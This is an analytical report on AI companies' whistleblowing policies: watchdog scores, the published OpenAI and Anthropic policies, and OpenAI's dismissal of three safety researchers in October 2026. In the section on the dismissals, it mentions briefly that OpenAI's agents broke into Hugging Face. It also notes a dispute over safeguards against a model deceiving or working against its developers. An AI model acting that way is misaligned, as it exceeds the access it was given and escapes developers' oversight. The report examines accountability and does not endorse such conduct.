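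xAI's own scores are a further reason for care. In its earlier answers, management had to approve an investigation and staff could not report anonymously. By December it was answering that investigators could act without approval and that staff could report anonymously, both of which sound like improvements. Its score still fell from 2.32 to 1.0. Nearly all of the fall came from AI-specific provisions, which went from 6 to 0 after xAI listed only violations of law among the concerns its policy covers. xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire, so the institute reused its old answers.

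### Policies and behaviour

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it has a comprehensive whistleblower policy, which it does not publish, and its policy score more than doubled in 2026. But Meta has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but said that enforcing the agreement undermined them.

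The indicator for culture and track record is meant to capture such cases. The institute considers it good practice, among other things, for a company to have an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The institute gives recent evidence twice the weight of older evidence. This indicator has no numerical score. A panel of outside experts considers the evidence the institute collects when grading each company's governance as a whole.

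Those governance grades alone are a weak measure of how companies handle whistleblowing, because they also cover matters such as legal structure, and each expert decides how much each indicator counts. Between July and December 2025, for example, Anthropic's whistleblowing policy score nearly doubled from 2.44, while its governance grade fell from A- to B-.

The evidence on culture also depends on what becomes public. For DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, the institute found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation. That could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid to talk, or that few journalists are asking. Stein-Perlman was reluctant to read anything into xAI's clean record for the same reason. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition on 3 June, before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, so the grades do not reflect that dispute.

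### The Midas Project

The Midas Project, a small American non-profit founded by Tyler Johnston, compares what AI companies promise with what they do. It has tracked whether companies published the safety frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and it logs changes to their policies, including unannounced ones. In June 2025 it and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, released the OpenAI Files. The collection uses press reports, legal documents and statements by former staff to criticise OpenAI's restructuring, its leaders' conduct and its approach to safety. It also covers the 2024 dispute over exit agreements.

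In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at this level against the model deceiving or working against its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. The dispute is largely about how to read OpenAI's framework, and the state's attorney general is responsible for enforcing the law.

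Little of this work is about whistleblowing policies. The Midas Project is mainly useful to whistleblowers as an example of how an outside group can use a company's published promise to make a specific accusation. An employee who knew that a company had skipped a required safeguard could cite the same promise when reporting it.

The group's dispute with OpenAI also exposed a risk for people who talk to watchdogs. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Johnston and the Midas Project in its court fight with Musk, who was suing to stop its restructuring. Johnston said the company wanted to know about the group's funding and everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it subpoenaed critics to find out who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Johnston said Musk had not funded his group.

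OpenAI may have had a legitimate question about Musk's role, but demanding the names of former employees goes well beyond funding. Even if a group resists such a demand, people with something to report may hesitate to contact it. The law normally protects a client's confidential conversations with a lawyer but gives much less protection to conversations with an advocacy group, which is another reason for an employee to see a lawyer first.

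### How a company could look better without protecting anyone

A company that wanted a better score from the Future of Life Institute could start by filling in the institute's questionnaire. Google and Meta each gained more than two points in the edition in which they did this, and neither had to publish its policy. A company could also choose the most generous answer wherever the wording allows it. To look better on culture, it could settle disputes quietly and discourage leaks, because the institute treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, even though it could mean that staff are frightened rather than satisfied.

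The easiest way for a company to avoid criticism from the Midas Project and the AI Lab Watch integrity page would be to promise less. Both compare a company's conduct with its words, so a vague safety framework gives them less to check than a precise one. OpenAI could prevent another accusation like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex either by adding the safeguards or by rewriting the disputed sentence. The Midas Project's log of policy changes partly addresses this problem because it can show when a company weakens a promise.

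The 2025 AI Lab Watch scorecard has no whistleblowing category to game. A company could dismantle its internal channel and lose no points directly.

The audited Level 2 figures that AIWI wants would be harder to fake. The Future of Life Institute scores companies on whether they measure how well their whistleblowing system works and whether they have it independently certified. In 2026, all nine companies scored zero on both.

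## Which companies answered, and what did they publish?

By January 2026, two of the six companies that AIWI rates had published a whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's policy covers almost any concern about the company, while Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI first published its policy nine months before AIWI's campaign began, so only the later revision could have been a response to it.

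### OpenAI

In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a three-page policy covering officers, employees and "extended workers". They could take a concern to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The policy forbade retaliation for concerns raised in good faith, even if they turned out to be unsubstantiated. It also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who reported anonymously.

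At OpenAI, designated staff investigated alleged breaches of law or company rules, and some categories went to the board's audit committee. Concerns about business or policy decisions, including product launches, went to the team responsible for the subject. If someone thought a release was dangerous but could not point to a broken rule, their concern might therefore have gone to the people planning the release.

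AIWI reviewed this policy with outside experts, including Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who convened the group behind the ISO 37002 guideline. AIWI identified seven problems likely to deter well-informed staff:

- The legal team, whose first duty is to the company, controlled the process.
- Nothing indicated independent oversight, for instance by the board.
- OpenAI did not commit to measuring or reporting how well the system worked.
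- Reporters had no right to hear what happened to their reports.
- Standard at-will employment terms probably overrode the promises.
- It was unclear which concerns would lead to an independent investigation.
- The policy did not explain who could learn a reporter's identity.

AIWI added that rival companies were unlikely to have stronger systems, because none of them had published a policy. That inference is weak. The Future of Life Institute scored Anthropic and Google slightly above OpenAI in 2026.

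On 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) replaced the policy with a 13-page version. The new version has a separate category, "AI Safety Concerns", for any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Examples in this category include weak safeguards and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks. The compliance team now runs the hotline and coordinates the reviews. Staff may also report to any government authority, including Congress and the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first.

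In a preliminary assessment, AIWI found that the new version fully or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. Those three were the larger role for the compliance team, the separate category for safety and a set of deadlines. AIWI described the first two as partial fixes.

OpenAI's response deadlines help less with safety concerns than AIWI's assessment suggests. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but both commitments are in the section on misconduct. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended. The compliance team may check on a reporter 30 to 45 days after a case closes, but mainly in cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment.

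A safety review is also narrower than an investigation. OpenAI says the review aims to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. In the earlier case of the dangerous model, the compliance team could find that senior executives had seen the test result and decided to release the model anyway, and close the review. The employee might do better to report the company's false public account of the test, which may be illegal and would then count as misconduct.

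The revision also weakened two parts of the 2024 policy, and AIWI's preliminary assessment mentioned neither. First, the main text no longer forbids staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. OpenAI states that it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify anyone and that it will respect requests for anonymity. The ban was valuable because SB 53 does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify a reporter.

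Second, the 2024 policy listed any violation of company rules on AI safety as a possible subject for a misconduct report. The new list includes only intentional violations of those rules, along with violations of law. An accidental breach of the Preparedness Framework would therefore probably get a safety review, without the deadlines.

AIWI listed several remaining gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI does not state that employees can enforce its promises, and it could still claim legal privilege over discussions of a report if the reporter later sued. It is unclear how independent the compliance team is of lawyers, human resources and executives. An employee who disagrees with the outcome cannot appeal or go directly to the board's safety committee. Only the appendix for the European Union requires OpenAI to get the reporter's consent before revealing their identity. The policy also contains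 nothing about monitoring the system or publishing results.

AIWI also found that the policy leaves out four duties under SB 53: monthly updates to the reporter, quarterly reports to officers and directors, notices telling staff of their rights, and a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI may do all of these things anyway, so the omissions do not prove that it is breaking the law. But the single 30-day update could mislead employees who are entitled to one every month. AIWI approved of OpenAI opening the anonymous channel to all staff, which SB 53 does not require.

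### Anthropic

Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the RSP, but not other misconduct or violations of law. Anthropic said other policies, not yet public, covered those. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments also has a short entry on a "Whistleblowing and Anti-retaliation Policy", but such a summary would earn only Level 0 on AIWI's scale.

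According to AIWI, people filing reports can stay anonymous by using a tool from NAVEX, the company whose hotline records were used in the George Washington University study. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president instead, so that the accused person doesn't handle the complaint. But the president is also a senior executive and may have approved the decision in question.

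Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but AIWI thinks research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models can also use the reporting channel. AIWI had not yet clarified this with Anthropic, nor the legal basis for a statement that the law protects people who raise RSP concerns internally. SB 53 might provide that basis for some staff, because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

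Anthropic also promised to check compliance with the policy through continuous monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI said Anthropic was the first leading AI company to publicly make this commitment, and would be the first anywhere to reach Level 2 if it published the results. Anthropic had already given some information about use of its reporting system in an RSP review with METR. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a zero for measuring how well its system works, but this may mean only that Anthropic had not shown the institute any evidence.

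The whistleblowing policy's scope depends on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), which Anthropic revises often and had brought to version 3.4 by July. When Anthropic removes a commitment from the RSP, employees can no longer use the whistleblowing policy to report a failure to meet it. In the dangerous-model case, they could use the channel only if the release broke a rule still in the RSP. OpenAI's safety category does not have this limit.

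The table compares the two policies. The Anthropic column relies on AIWI's description, and "none described" means that AIWI mentioned no such provision.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| People covered | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services; also former staff and job applicants where EU law requires it | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners and evaluators |
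| Anonymity | Hotline that allows anonymous two-way contact | Anonymous reports through NAVEX |
| Recipient | Compliance team; for misconduct also managers, human resources, legal or security | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
| Route to the board | Staff handling the report may pass it to the audit or safety committee; no direct route for the reporter | None described |
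| Deadlines | Misconduct: acknowledgement in 2 business days, update in 30 days. Safety concerns: none | None described |
| Appeals | None | None described |
| Published results | None promised | Monitoring and reviews promised, but no commitment to publish results described |

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral

In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published none or only fragments of their whistleblowing policies. Its January review again listed the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as unpublished.

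As of the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta had still not published its policy and Google had reported no changes. xAI's last known position is from 2025.

xAI is the only one of the four whose reason for secrecy is on record, namely that the policy applies only to its own employees. Google's earlier mention of several internal policies comes closest to a second reason, since a company with its rules spread over many documents has no single policy to publish. That is a practical difficulty, but Google could publish the relevant passages together, and AIWI's Level 1 already allows for several versions of a policy. Mistral is a French company, so the EU Whistleblowing Directive gives its staff enforceable rights whatever its own policy promises. They would still need to know whom to contact inside the company.

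### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic publish?

OpenAI's first publication came in October 2024, and AIWI's campaign cannot explain it. The dispute earlier that year over the company's exit agreements is a much more likely cause. That dispute does not explain the whole system, because OpenAI (2026), in a statement issued with the new policy, said its Integrity Line dated from April 2024, the month before Vox reported on the agreements.

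The causes of the January 2026 revision are harder to separate. SB 53 took effect that month, and the new policy names the Act and lists the attorney general's hotline as a way for staff to report violations of it. Some of the appendix comes from European and other foreign law. AIWI had also sent OpenAI its criticisms and discussed them with the company, but OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received them.

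SB 53 cannot account for every change, because it does not require OpenAI to acknowledge a report within two days or to check in with the person who made it after the case closes. AIWI had criticised OpenAI for not keeping people who made reports informed. But prompt acknowledgement is common advice, so a lawyer might have added it anyway. AIWI could have influenced the details of a revision that OpenAI had already decided to make. Dated drafts from before and after OpenAI received the criticisms would show whether it did.

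AIWI said Anthropic was the first company to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. It is plausible that Anthropic faced no scandal, although it had removed non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements in 2024. It is doubtful that it faced no regulatory pressure, because it published only weeks before SB 53 took effect, and its policy deals with breaches of a safety framework, one of the Act's main subjects. However, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to make the policy public.

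The campaign was less than five months old when Anthropic published its policy, and the Future of Life Institute was also asking companies to publish. AIWI welcomed the policy but did not claim to have caused it, and reported no earlier talks with Anthropic about it. AIWI also listed basic points that still needed clarifying, which suggests it had little part in the drafting. Public pressure may have affected the decision to publish, but the only evidence is the timing, which SB 53 would explain at least as well.

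### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, around the start of October 2026, less than nine months after its revised policy took effect. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of breaking its rules on sensitive information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Bloomberg* report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It later said that each researcher had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations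 went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

The researchers gave their own accounts on X, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) summarised:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine the Hugging Face incident. He said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
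- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext.
- Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had previously needed the inbox for work, she said, and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

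In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three warned that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly. They also urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. NPR quoted an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can find a real breach of its rules and still punish it more harshly because the employee is inconvenient. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or explained what was wrong with Korbak's messages to METR, so outsiders cannot judge whether its response was proportionate. Wang's case differs from the other two because it concerns access to a mailbox. It is unclear from the public accounts whether OpenAI objected to her having that access or to how she used it.

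OpenAI's published policy would probably not have protected what the company accused them of doing. It protects staff who raise concerns internally or report to a government authority, but METR and Redwood Research are private organisations. It also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and improper access to systems as misconduct. Even the EU appendix describes protection for disclosures to the media or civil society only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or the failure of an earlier report.

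But the policy does not define "unauthorised" for someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator. Korbak had permission to talk to METR, so the question is whether he had permission to share what he did. The policy would forbid any dismissal whose real reason was a safety concern raised inside the company, as the researchers suspect, but they would have to prove that motive. The policy does not entitle them to written reasons or an appeal, and it directs complaints of retaliation back to the company.

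The law also offers little help. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who co-wrote the hypothetical case of the dangerous model, wrote in a post Nolan quoted that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations. He thought there probably should not be one, but withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three.

AIWI's leader, Koch, was more sympathetic to the researchers and used Balesni's account in his opinion article to argue against leaving AI companies to police themselves. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of calling for slower development while firing the people hired to keep the public safe. Democratic congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

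Bullock's position conflicts with the 2024 open letter, whose signatories wanted an anonymous route to a suitable independent organisation as well as to regulators. Such an organisation may understand a test result better than a government office. But a company has good reason not to let each employee decide which outsiders may see its secrets. The company could meet both concerns by naming an approved evaluator in its whistleblowing policy and listing what staff may tell the evaluator without asking first. OpenAI already gives METR access to some internal records, but its policy does not name METR or any other evaluator that staff can take concerns to.
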